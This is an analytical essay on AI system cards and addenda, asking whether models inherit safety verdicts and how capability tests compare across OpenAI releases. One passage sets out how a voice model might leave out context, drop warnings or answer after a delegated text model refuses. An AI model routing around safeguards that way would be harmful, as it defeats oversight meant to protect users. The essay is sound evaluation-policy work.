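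Internal and external red teamers tested the models in several languages without the surrounding filters. They began before the models had any safety training, to establish a baseline, and ran two more rounds as the safeguards improved. Their topics included childlike voices, speaker identification, scams and distorted audio. OpenAI found that the models already complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation, and concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It called the resulting safeguards robust but published no failure rates, so readers can't tell whether it had fixed the weakness to noise and interruptions that it reported for GPT-4o.

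OpenAI also built filters that check both sides of the conversation as it happens. They can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Unlike an image filter, which can finish before the user sees anything, a live speech filter may cut in after the user has heard part of the answer. OpenAI didn't report how quickly its filters react.

### When two models share an answer

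OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly count as High in any catastrophic-risk category "when operating without delegation". This finding therefore covers only the voice model, while the content tests also cover the text model it delegates to. In the product, that can be a flagship text model, and OpenAI treats its recent flagships as High in biology.

For biological risk, OpenAI wrote that the voice product "inherits the safeguards of those underlying models". OpenAI accepts that the text model may be dangerous and relies on its safeguards still working when another model sends it queries. The inherited claims in the GPT-4V card and the GPT-4o addendum instead concerned what a model was unable to do.

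A delegated answer involves four steps:

1. The voice model decides whether to answer by itself or delegate.
2. If it delegates, it passes a request to the text model.
3. The text model does the work or refuses.
4. The voice model speaks the result.

OpenAI claims that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. This is convincing for the third step, but the other steps depend on the voice model. The voice model might leave out a detail that would have made the text model refuse, such as the user's stated purpose or the fact that the user sounds like a child. It might also drop a warning from the text model's answer, or attempt the task itself after the text model refuses. The card doesn't describe what passes between the models.

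The text model's refusal rate may not match the product's, because the voice model answers some requests itself. Suppose users make 1,000 forbidden requests by voice. The voice model delegates 600 to the text model, which refuses 98% of them, and handles the other 400 itself, refusing 90%. Users get 12 forbidden answers from the text model and 40 from the voice model, so the product refuses 94.8% of requests, although the text model's own card would show 98%.

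OpenAI judged the voice model to be well below High, which makes the 40 less worrying for biological weapons because the model has less knowledge that could help. The 12 matter more, and their number depends on how accurately the voice model passes on requests. OpenAI could measure this by asking the same forbidden biology questions in writing and by voice and comparing the refusal rates, but it reported no such test. It added monitors that can end a call and said it takes action against repeat offenders, but it gave no scores for these safeguards.

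The reasoning on cybersecurity is more precise. The voice models could not run code and had little access to tools except through the models they called. OpenAI promised to reassess the safeguards before giving the voice models more tools, a change that would make this reasoning outdated.

OpenAI ran no tests for AI self-improvement because the voice models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several general evaluations that it didn't name. Like Google's comparisons for its audio models, this one sets a sound upper limit on the voice models' self-improvement capability if the evaluations cover the relevant skills. The voice models' ability to delegate to a text model matters little here, since a researcher who wanted the text model's help could use it directly.

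### GPT-Live-1.1 and a choice of second model

OpenAI soon changed which models GPT-Live-1 could delegate to. According to OpenAI, developers can have it delegate reasoning and tool use to GPT-6 Astra or to a third-party model. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, a level that none of its models had reached when it wrote the July card. Work delegated to a third-party model gets whatever safeguards another company has built, which may be very little. It is still true that delegated work receives the safeguards of the model doing it, but readers can no longer infer from this how strong those safeguards are.

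OpenAI lists a separate system card for the next version, GPT-Live-1.1, rather than an addendum to the July card. 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026) reports that the model had powered voice for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers since October 15 and that OpenAI opened it to developers in November. Developers choose the model behind it, which can work through a complex task while the conversation continues. The new version also follows instructions better and recognizes letters and numbers more reliably.

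Better speech recognition may make voice models less safe, since Savoldi and colleagues found that some of GPT-realtime-2's answers were harmless because the model misunderstood the request. A model that recognizes account numbers correctly will also recognize quantities and chemical names correctly, so an older voice model's safety scores can overstate its successor's safety.

Between the two versions, OpenAI added a safeguard. It announced in a July 31 update to *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) that supported audio would carry Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark and that OpenAI's public verification tool could detect it. The July card doesn't mention watermarks.

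### Addenda for new versions of the same model

By 2026, addenda also documented new versions of models that added no new modality. An early example is the GPT-5 addendum on sensitive conversations. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. It published the addendum on October 27, more than three weeks after the update.

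The addendum compared the October version with the August 15 version. Both were known as GPT-5, but the original card described a model that many people were no longer using.

In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards were "largely the same" as those in GPT-5's card and supplied new baseline scores. It also added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. On mental health, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 but better than the August version. Without the October addendum, readers could have compared it only with the August version and would have seen an improvement.

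OpenAI also began to report measurements from live use, which it said show how common a problem is and can detect changes in how people behave. The tests before release are closer to a worst case because they use very long conversations that already contain bad answers from older models. A model can do worse on one kind of measurement without doing worse on the other.

### The GPT-5.6 update of August 2026

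OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers new versions of two models, Sol and Luna, that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier, in July. The July versions stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were available at once. OpenAI reran most of the biological tests on the new versions rather than assume its July conclusions still held.

| Biological test | Level | Threshold | Result for the August models |
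|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | Both above |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | High | 54% | Both below; Sol scored 44% |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | High | 80% | Both above; Luna scored 83% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | High | 36.4% | Both above |
| Picking out the protein that binds to a target | Critical | 30% | Below |
| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins | Critical | Beat a free design tool 90% of the time | Below |
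| Predicting how well altered viral shells package | Critical | 0.600 | Not run; July's Sol scored 0.529 |

Each model scored above the threshold on three of the four High tests and on neither of the two Critical tests that OpenAI ran. OpenAI skipped the third Critical test because its rule requires a majority, so one more result could not have changed the verdict. Readers can check this logic, which makes it a much better reason for leaving out a test than a general statement that a model hasn't changed.

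For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested near-final versions of the models and said it had added no new cyber training afterwards. Luna passed the threshold on capture-the-flag challenges but missed it on CVE-Bench, the test of real web vulnerabilities, and failed five of 13 scenarios on the cyber range. In late 2025 OpenAI had considered strong results on all three tests necessary for High capability, a standard Luna would not have met. OpenAI still rated it High, in line with the July version, which is a cautious choice that the scores alone don't explain.

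OpenAI again ran no tests for AI self-improvement, because Sol's general capabilities were similar to those of the July release. The update's verdict in that category is therefore carried over from earlier work, while its verdicts in the other two categories are based on tests.

The August versions use the July models' safeguards, and OpenAI referred readers to the GPT-5.6 card for details. OpenAI repeated its tests of whether the models themselves refuse dangerous biology requests. On the most severe requests, the share of safe answers was 0.954 for the August version of Sol, compared with 0.943 for July's. The separate monitors that watch conversations may work just as well on the new versions, which have similar capabilities and the same purpose, but OpenAI did not publish new scores for them.

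Even a small update needs content tests because it can lower a model's scores. OpenAI reported that Sol scored lower than the model it replaced in ChatGPT on sexual content (0.914, down from 0.970), gore (0.765, down from 0.827) and simulated long conversations about self-harm (0.901, down from 0.967). The self-harm drop was statistically significant. OpenAI saw no matching rise in bad responses during trials with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy. For sexual content, it relied on an extra filter.

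### The GPT-6 family

OpenAI used several formats for GPT-6 within three months. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22. A week later, it added another appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. A change log records these additions.

Separate documents followed in October. The table covers OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (all 2026).

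| Document | Areas assessed for the new version | Earlier card or model it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna update, October 7 | Forbidden content, teenage users, image input, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, factual errors, alignment | The September versions, covered in an appendix to Astra's card |
| GPT-6.1 Terra addendum, October 26 | The same areas, plus the safety of actions it takes as an agent | GPT-6 Astra's card |
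| GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum, October 30 | Usefulness for research, biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | The title names none |

Luna received a further addendum for a version dated October 29, only 22 days after the previous update.

The choice of Astra as the reference for Terra is open to question. Terra is a cheap, fast model that OpenAI built for work such as filling in forms and reading invoices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents it as the successor to GPT-5.6 Terra, which has the same role. But the post also reports that Terra matches Astra on a benchmark of professional computer tasks, at a tenth of the price per token. Although Terra is the smaller model, it may not be weaker in every respect, so Astra's card doesn't set a simple upper limit on what Terra can do.

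The addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, the model for biological research, covers more areas of catastrophic risk than its predecessor's card, which covered only biology. The new addendum has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as well as eight biological tests. Some of these tests are close to the model's intended work, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells. Testing such a model most heavily in biology makes sense because training meant to help legitimate researchers could also help someone with harmful aims.

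OpenAI returned to a full card for its next major update. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has its own assessment in all three categories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's main finding, that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to be High in AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have been below that level less than 11 weeks earlier. OpenAI had skipped self-improvement tests for both GPT-Live and the August update, which was reasonable because those models were no more capable than ones it had already assessed. But if OpenAI had treated GPT-6.2 Astra as a minor update and carried over the old rating, the rating would have been wrong.

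### Why scores from different cards are hard to compare

In the August update, OpenAI warned that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable", because policies, graders and datasets change over time. Scores within one table are a more reliable way to judge whether an update made a model safer, because OpenAI reran the older models for the comparison.

The name of an earlier model in a comparison may not identify a fixed version. OpenAI takes comparison scores from the latest version of each earlier model, as it noted in GPT-5's card. The August update lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant separately, and their scores for avoiding gore were 0.604 at first, 0.797 after the May update and 0.827 after the June update. The August version of Sol scored 0.765, which is much better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant but worse than both updated versions. A single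 figure for "GPT-5.5 Instant" would hide how much the comparison depends on the version used.

OpenAI also changes its test sets between reports. In February 2026, it reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed 80% of the scenarios on its cyber range. In the August update, the same model scored 76.9%. OpenAI used 15 scenarios in February and 13 in August, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model became worse. OpenAI also chose the 63 capture-the-flag challenges in the August test because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them. Sol solved 97% of these, but this score can't be compared with the 76% that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored on an earlier set.

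The August update used a higher benchmark than the Codex cards for the same test, which covers errors in published laboratory procedures. The Codex cards used the median expert's score, 42%, and the update used the 80th percentile, 54%. Sol scored 44%, so under the older standard it would have exceeded the benchmark on all four High tests instead of three.

OpenAI retired two prompt-injection tests in the Astra card because recent models almost always passed them, which ends comparisons between models on those tests. It also renamed its main content score from not_unsafe to "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. Nineteen days after release, it corrected Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the original test incorrectly. Anyone who had copied the first figures into a comparison would need to notice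 the change log to correct them.

Missing sample sizes also make the results harder to interpret. In the August update's tests for teenage users, the score on eating disorders rose from 0.635 for the previous model to 0.808 for Sol, yet OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences. Under a simple test that treats every prompt as independent, a gap that wide would be significant with about 50 or more prompts per model. OpenAI may have used a stricter method, but without the number of prompts, readers can't tell whether the gap is a real improvement or noise.

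OpenAI has good reasons for most of these changes. A test that every model passes is useless for finding new faults, and a published test can leak into training data. OpenAI could still keep a small private set of prompts and their grader unchanged, and run them on every new version alongside the current tests. These prompts would gradually become too easy to measure progress, but they would still show when an update had made a model worse.

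## Is inheriting a parent model's verdict justified?

Developers usually inherit a verdict in a sentence or two and leave most of the argument unstated. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument's general form: system X is similar to system Y, Y is safe, so X is safe. Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn that the argument weakens as the systems diverge in design or context. In one example, a developer considers a diagnostic tool safe because it differs only in its interface from a tool that hospitals have used safely for two years.

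Whether the old verdict still holds for a new modality depends on which of four arguments the developer is making, because each needs different evidence. All four are more specific than saying that the new modality looks like a mere change of interface.

### The modality adds no capability

1. The parent model is below the threshold for severe harm.
2. The new modality doesn't make the model more useful for causing that harm.
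3. Therefore the extended model is also below the threshold.

OpenAI used this argument for image input in the GPT-4V card. The best evidence for it would come from a trial in which some people use the new modality and others don't, and all attempt harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Some tasks should be ones where the modality could plausibly help, such as working out from a photograph why an experiment failed. If the people using the modality did clearly better, that would refute the argument. The expert review of pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 casts doubt on the argument but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI reported no comparison with written answers.

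A small test can miss a real gain. For updates, Lee and colleagues suggest showing "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version. Suppose a model answers 40% of 50 biology questions correctly without images, and 52% of another 50 with them. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the results are compatible with a true gain of about 30 points. It is better to decide in advance how large a gain would matter, then show that the true gain is very probably smaller. Lee and colleagues recommend this method for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces. The method needs far more data. If both versions scored 40%, ruling out a gain of more than five points would take about 740 questions for each, or fewer if both answered the same ones.

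### The system cannot cause the harm at all

1. Causing the harm requires certain abilities, such as running code.
2. A system of this kind lacks them.
3. Therefore it cannot cause the harm, whatever other models can do.

OpenAI made this argument from inability for Sora. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a much more demanding version. A red team lists the ways an unrestricted model could cause unacceptable harm, then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do before it could cause harm in any of those ways. The model must fail these tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to succeed at them. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities, that the red team is about as good as real users at finding harmful strategies, and that the model will stay incapable as people modify it.

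The condition about modification applies to every addendum because every new feature is a modification. For example, connecting a video generator, which can't run code, to a coding agent creates a product that can. The argument would also fail if the model succeeded on a proxy task.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments at first but not in the long run, because models will eventually cross dangerous thresholds. OpenAI already treats its main models as High in biology, so it has to show that its safeguards for those models prevent serious misuse.

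### The developer tested the parent at its strongest

1. The developer brought out the parent's full ability, and the parent stayed below the threshold.
2. The variant is no more capable in the relevant area.
3. Therefore the variant is below the threshold.

Google DeepMind uses a version of this argument for its audio models. The argument is attractive because one expensive assessment can cover a whole family of models. To establish it, a developer would have to compare the two models in the specific area of risk and show that its tests came close to the parent's limit.

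In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) argues that companies often fail to bring out their models' full ability. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If the parent's score is that far below its real ability, a variant can be dangerous even if it is no stronger than the parent.

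Stein-Perlman also notes that Anthropic repeatedly described Claude Sonnet 4 as less capable than Claude Opus 4. This couldn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 itself might have dangerous capabilities. A comparison with a stronger model shows that the weaker one is safe only if the stronger model is below the threshold for dangerous capabilities.

A variant can also outperform its parent, as GPT-5-Codex did on OpenAI's cyber range. OpenAI's Pro models, a less obvious case, seem to use the same underlying model as the Thinking versions but spend more computing power on each answer by running several lines of reasoning in parallel. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) describe accidentally running a set of biology research tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and noticing a large gain. On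 questions about scientific figures, Pro scored 78.3% without tools, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They could not find any safety results for Pro to compare this with.

For GPT-5, OpenAI called its results for the Thinking model "strong proxies" for Pro and did not rerun most of the tests. It made an exception for biology, because Pro's extra computing power could raise scores and GPT-5 Thinking was already near the High threshold. Retesting a variant when its parent is near a threshold is a sensible rule in general, because a smaller gain is then enough to make the parent's verdict wrong for the variant.

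### Safety training carries over

1. The parent refuses dangerous requests.
2. It reacts to what a request means, whatever form the request takes.
3. Therefore the extended model refuses them too.

A developer can test this by making the same forbidden requests in both modalities. The test should include noisy recordings, and requests whose meaning is clear only when the model combines a picture with text. A large gap in refusals would defeat the argument for inheriting the verdict. Zhang and colleagues found such a gap in GPT-5.4-mini, whose refusals dropped by 26 points when requests came with images. Other models in the academic studies showed almost no drop, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another. These tests measure only the model's own refusals, so the filters around it need separate tests.

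### Why capability and safeguards need separate verdicts

A new modality can weaken a model's safeguards without adding to its knowledge. Suppose a model rated High in biology can answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions correctly, whether in writing or in pictures. Its filters stop 98% of forbidden written answers but only 80% of forbidden pictures. If the model attempts 1,000 answers in each format, 12 correct written answers and 120 correct pictures reach users. A capability test would give both formats the same score, even though ten times as many correct answers reach users as pictures.

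Weaker safeguards matter much less when a model has little dangerous knowledge, as with GPT-4o's less reliable refusals in noisy audio. For catastrophic risk, a developer can tolerate some uncertainty about its filters when it inherits a low rating, but not when it inherits a High one, because it then relies on the safeguards to justify the release.

A modality can also make known information easier for a novice to use, as a labelled drawing or spoken guidance might. This should count as added capability even if the model has learned nothing new, but tests of knowledge or refusals would not measure it.

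### How a chain of references weakens a verdict

The table shows the most recent evidence OpenAI had reported on catastrophic risk at four releases.

| Release | What OpenAI had last tested |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 in text |
| GPT-4V | GPT-4 in text |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o in text, plus persuasion by voice |
| 4o image generation | GPT-4o in text, plus persuasion by voice |

OpenAI ran new tests for GPT-4o, so the verdict on the image generator did not depend on evidence from 2023. But OpenAI did not measure at any of these releases how much image inputs or outputs added to the risk. By March 2025, a user could send GPT-4o a photograph and get a diagram back, and none of the reported tests covered this combination.

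In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) explains how a series of sound studies can fail to support a conclusion. Two studies form a chain only if the second starts from what the first established. Reynolds checks this by comparing the object tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. OpenAI's inference from GPT-4 to GPT-4V fails on conditions, because the tests used text but the verdict covered images.

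In a hypothetical example, Reynolds describes a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant materials, and lawyers who catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a legal research product. Both figures are accurate, but neither measures how often the product fails to find an important case. If it fails in 20% of requests and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos are defective. Similarly, a developer can have a good biology test and a good text filter but no evidence about how the system handles a dangerous diagram.

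Reynolds also shows that a chain can fail even when the studies match. Reviewers might catch 90% of errors on average but miss the subtler errors that the best systems make. A monitor's average catch rate could mislead in the same way if its failures are concentrated in a new modality.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose a developer considers a feature important only if it raises novices' success rate by at least five percentage points. Image input adds three points, voice adds three and image output adds three. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, every feature falls below the threshold, but together they add nine points.

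Medical statisticians call a similar problem bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for AI software that classifies patients. Each new version was 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure of accuracy and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated between versions, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each version only with the last approved one let both measures fall well below where they started.

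Comparing each version only with the original performed worst in a second simulation, in which versions improved for a while and then fluctuated, because software could lose all its gains and still match the original. Policies that compared each new version with every approved predecessor limited the decline. For catastrophic risk, the developer is worried about capability rising rather than accuracy falling, but it can use a similar remedy and compare the complete product, with all its features on, to the last fully assessed version. Anthropic's rule about six months of accumulated improvements addresses the same problem, although it is based on time rather than measured risk.

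Carrying results forward is safest under the assumptions in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024). This mathematical model puts dangers on a single scale and assumes that the tests stay the same and that old results still hold as AI improves. After each advance, only the tests between the old capability level and the new one provide new information. A new modality can break the assumption about old results, because an AI model that couldn't explain a procedure in writing might be able to draw it.

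### The case for short addenda

The first argument for short documents is speed. In December 2024, OpenAI published a card for its reasoning model o1 that included some results from an earlier version of the model. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that "progress is so rapid that we must write more of these model cards". Roon added that the catastrophic-risk tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its best scores. Under time pressure, repeating every test for every feature would either delay releases or take staff away from studying new risks.

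Short addenda also avoid repetition. When OpenAI released o3-pro, it referred readers to the o3 card because both used the same underlying model. A reader who knows the parent's card can find what is new in a few pages, such as the "marginal risks" in the GPT-4o image addendum. McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* describes another way to reduce repetition, a Safety Evaluations Hub where OpenAI planned to update test results alongside major releases.

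Some standard tests are also a poor use of effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex* includes the company's usual conversational tests for consistency, but OpenAI wrote that it didn't believe they reflected the real-world risk of a coding model. Tests for destructive actions and hacking are more relevant to such a model. A short document with well-chosen tests can be more informative than a long one full of routine scores.

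OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, made a related case for GPT-4.1, which the company launched in April 2025 without a safety report. He said the model is no more intelligent than o3 and adds no "new modalities or ways of interacting", according to Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model*. This is a reasonable defence of GPT-4.1, but it implies that a new modality calls for more scrutiny. By that standard, OpenAI had more reason to run new catastrophic-risk tests on GPT-4o's image generator, which it had launched a month earlier without any.

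### Objections and replies

Zvi Mowshowitz rejected Roon's explanation. His main complaint in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* is that OpenAI tested a weaker model than the one it released. Roon meant to reassure people by writing that the final version was better. But a developer that wants to rule out danger needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and results from a weaker version don't provide one. Inheriting a verdict from an earlier checkpoint is safe only if the later one is no more capable.

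Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected to o3-pro's missing system card, arguing that in such a card "the model isn't the only thing that matters". Brundage accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons to skip a full assessment, for example if the results would be much the same, but thought "they should just say that". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, took a similar position when the company dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned models. CyberScoop quotes Adler as saying that people can disagree about whether such tests are necessary, but that OpenAI should be clearer that it has backed away from them. A sentence or two in an addendum would answer much of this criticism with almost no extra work.

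Besides an explanation, Mahajan and the co-author wanted test results for the strongest systems, which they argued outsiders need to follow how risks are changing. They proposed that a small independent team test such systems after release. A commenter replied that OpenAI's tests should already show that the underlying model is safe even if someone builds malicious software around it, so Pro should add no danger. Outsiders can also get fairly close to Pro by asking the ordinary model many times and having a model choose the best answer. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post to acknowledge that Pro was probably not a separate model, but kept their recommendations because OpenAI had considered the difference large enough to test GPT-5 Pro in biology. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's filters.

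Another objection is that developers often wait for signs of a change before they test for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes Google DeepMind's commitment to test models that have "meaningful new capabilities" or a material increase in performance. By the time a company notices a jump, it may be too large for the existing safeguards. Google also runs general tests to detect such jumps, which partly answers the objection, but those tests would have to cover the new modality to detect a jump in it.

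An addendum that relies on a parent model's card inherits the card's gaps as well as its verdict, so it can't be better supported than the card. Reed and colleagues checked developers' reports against STREAM, a list of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3, which codex-1 relied on, at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. These gaps are a more serious problem for addenda than short cards are, though in Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI's full card seems "stingy" beside Anthropic's much longer ones.

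Outside testers can have trouble checking even a single release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards to fix a problem, but the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration. OpenAI replied that its own external red teaming had confirmed that the fix worked. The public had to take OpenAI's word for this, as readers do when an addendum cites safeguards that no outsider has tested in the new modality.

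### How other fields handle changes

Software engineers rerun old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken, a practice called regression testing. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) applied it to five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, which labeled two sets of comments as toxic or non-toxic. They treated every move from an older model to a newer one as an update and tested each with four prompts. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons. In one set, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the data but 90% of the new errors. The models are old and the task is narrow, but the result shows why one average score is poor evidence that an update changed nothing.

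Ma and colleagues also explain that a failed test usually reveals a bug in ordinary software, but a language model's individual answers change with almost every update. They therefore recommend tracking groups of similar cases and raising an alarm when a group's score falls too far. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases and past failures, which developers would rerun whenever they change the model, its prompts or its documents. This could detect weakened refusals, but the paper doesn't list a new modality as a reason to rerun the set, and old cases can't reveal a danger that appears only in pictures or speech.

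Medical regulators have a formal process that resembles inheritance. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) describes how US manufacturers can get an AI device approved by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A regulator judges that claim, whereas AI developers judge their own claims of equivalence. Medical devices also have a defined purpose, and Feng and colleagues assumed in their simulations that it stays the same. A chat model has no fixed purpose, and people use it for different things once it can generate images or speech.

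Aviation has a stricter rule. According to *Static vs. Dynamic*, a blog post about AI in aircraft, a model retrained on flight data has to go through safety assurance again. A similar rule for AI developers would prevent coding variants from inheriting their parent models' verdicts. The comparison has limits because, according to Lee and colleagues, engineers can specify a conventional aircraft system in detail and list its hazards in advance, while developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training. Repeating all the old tests could therefore miss a new ability. The aviation rule also depends on retraining, so it might not have applied to GPT-4V, which gave the public a new way to use a model that OpenAI had finished training the year before.
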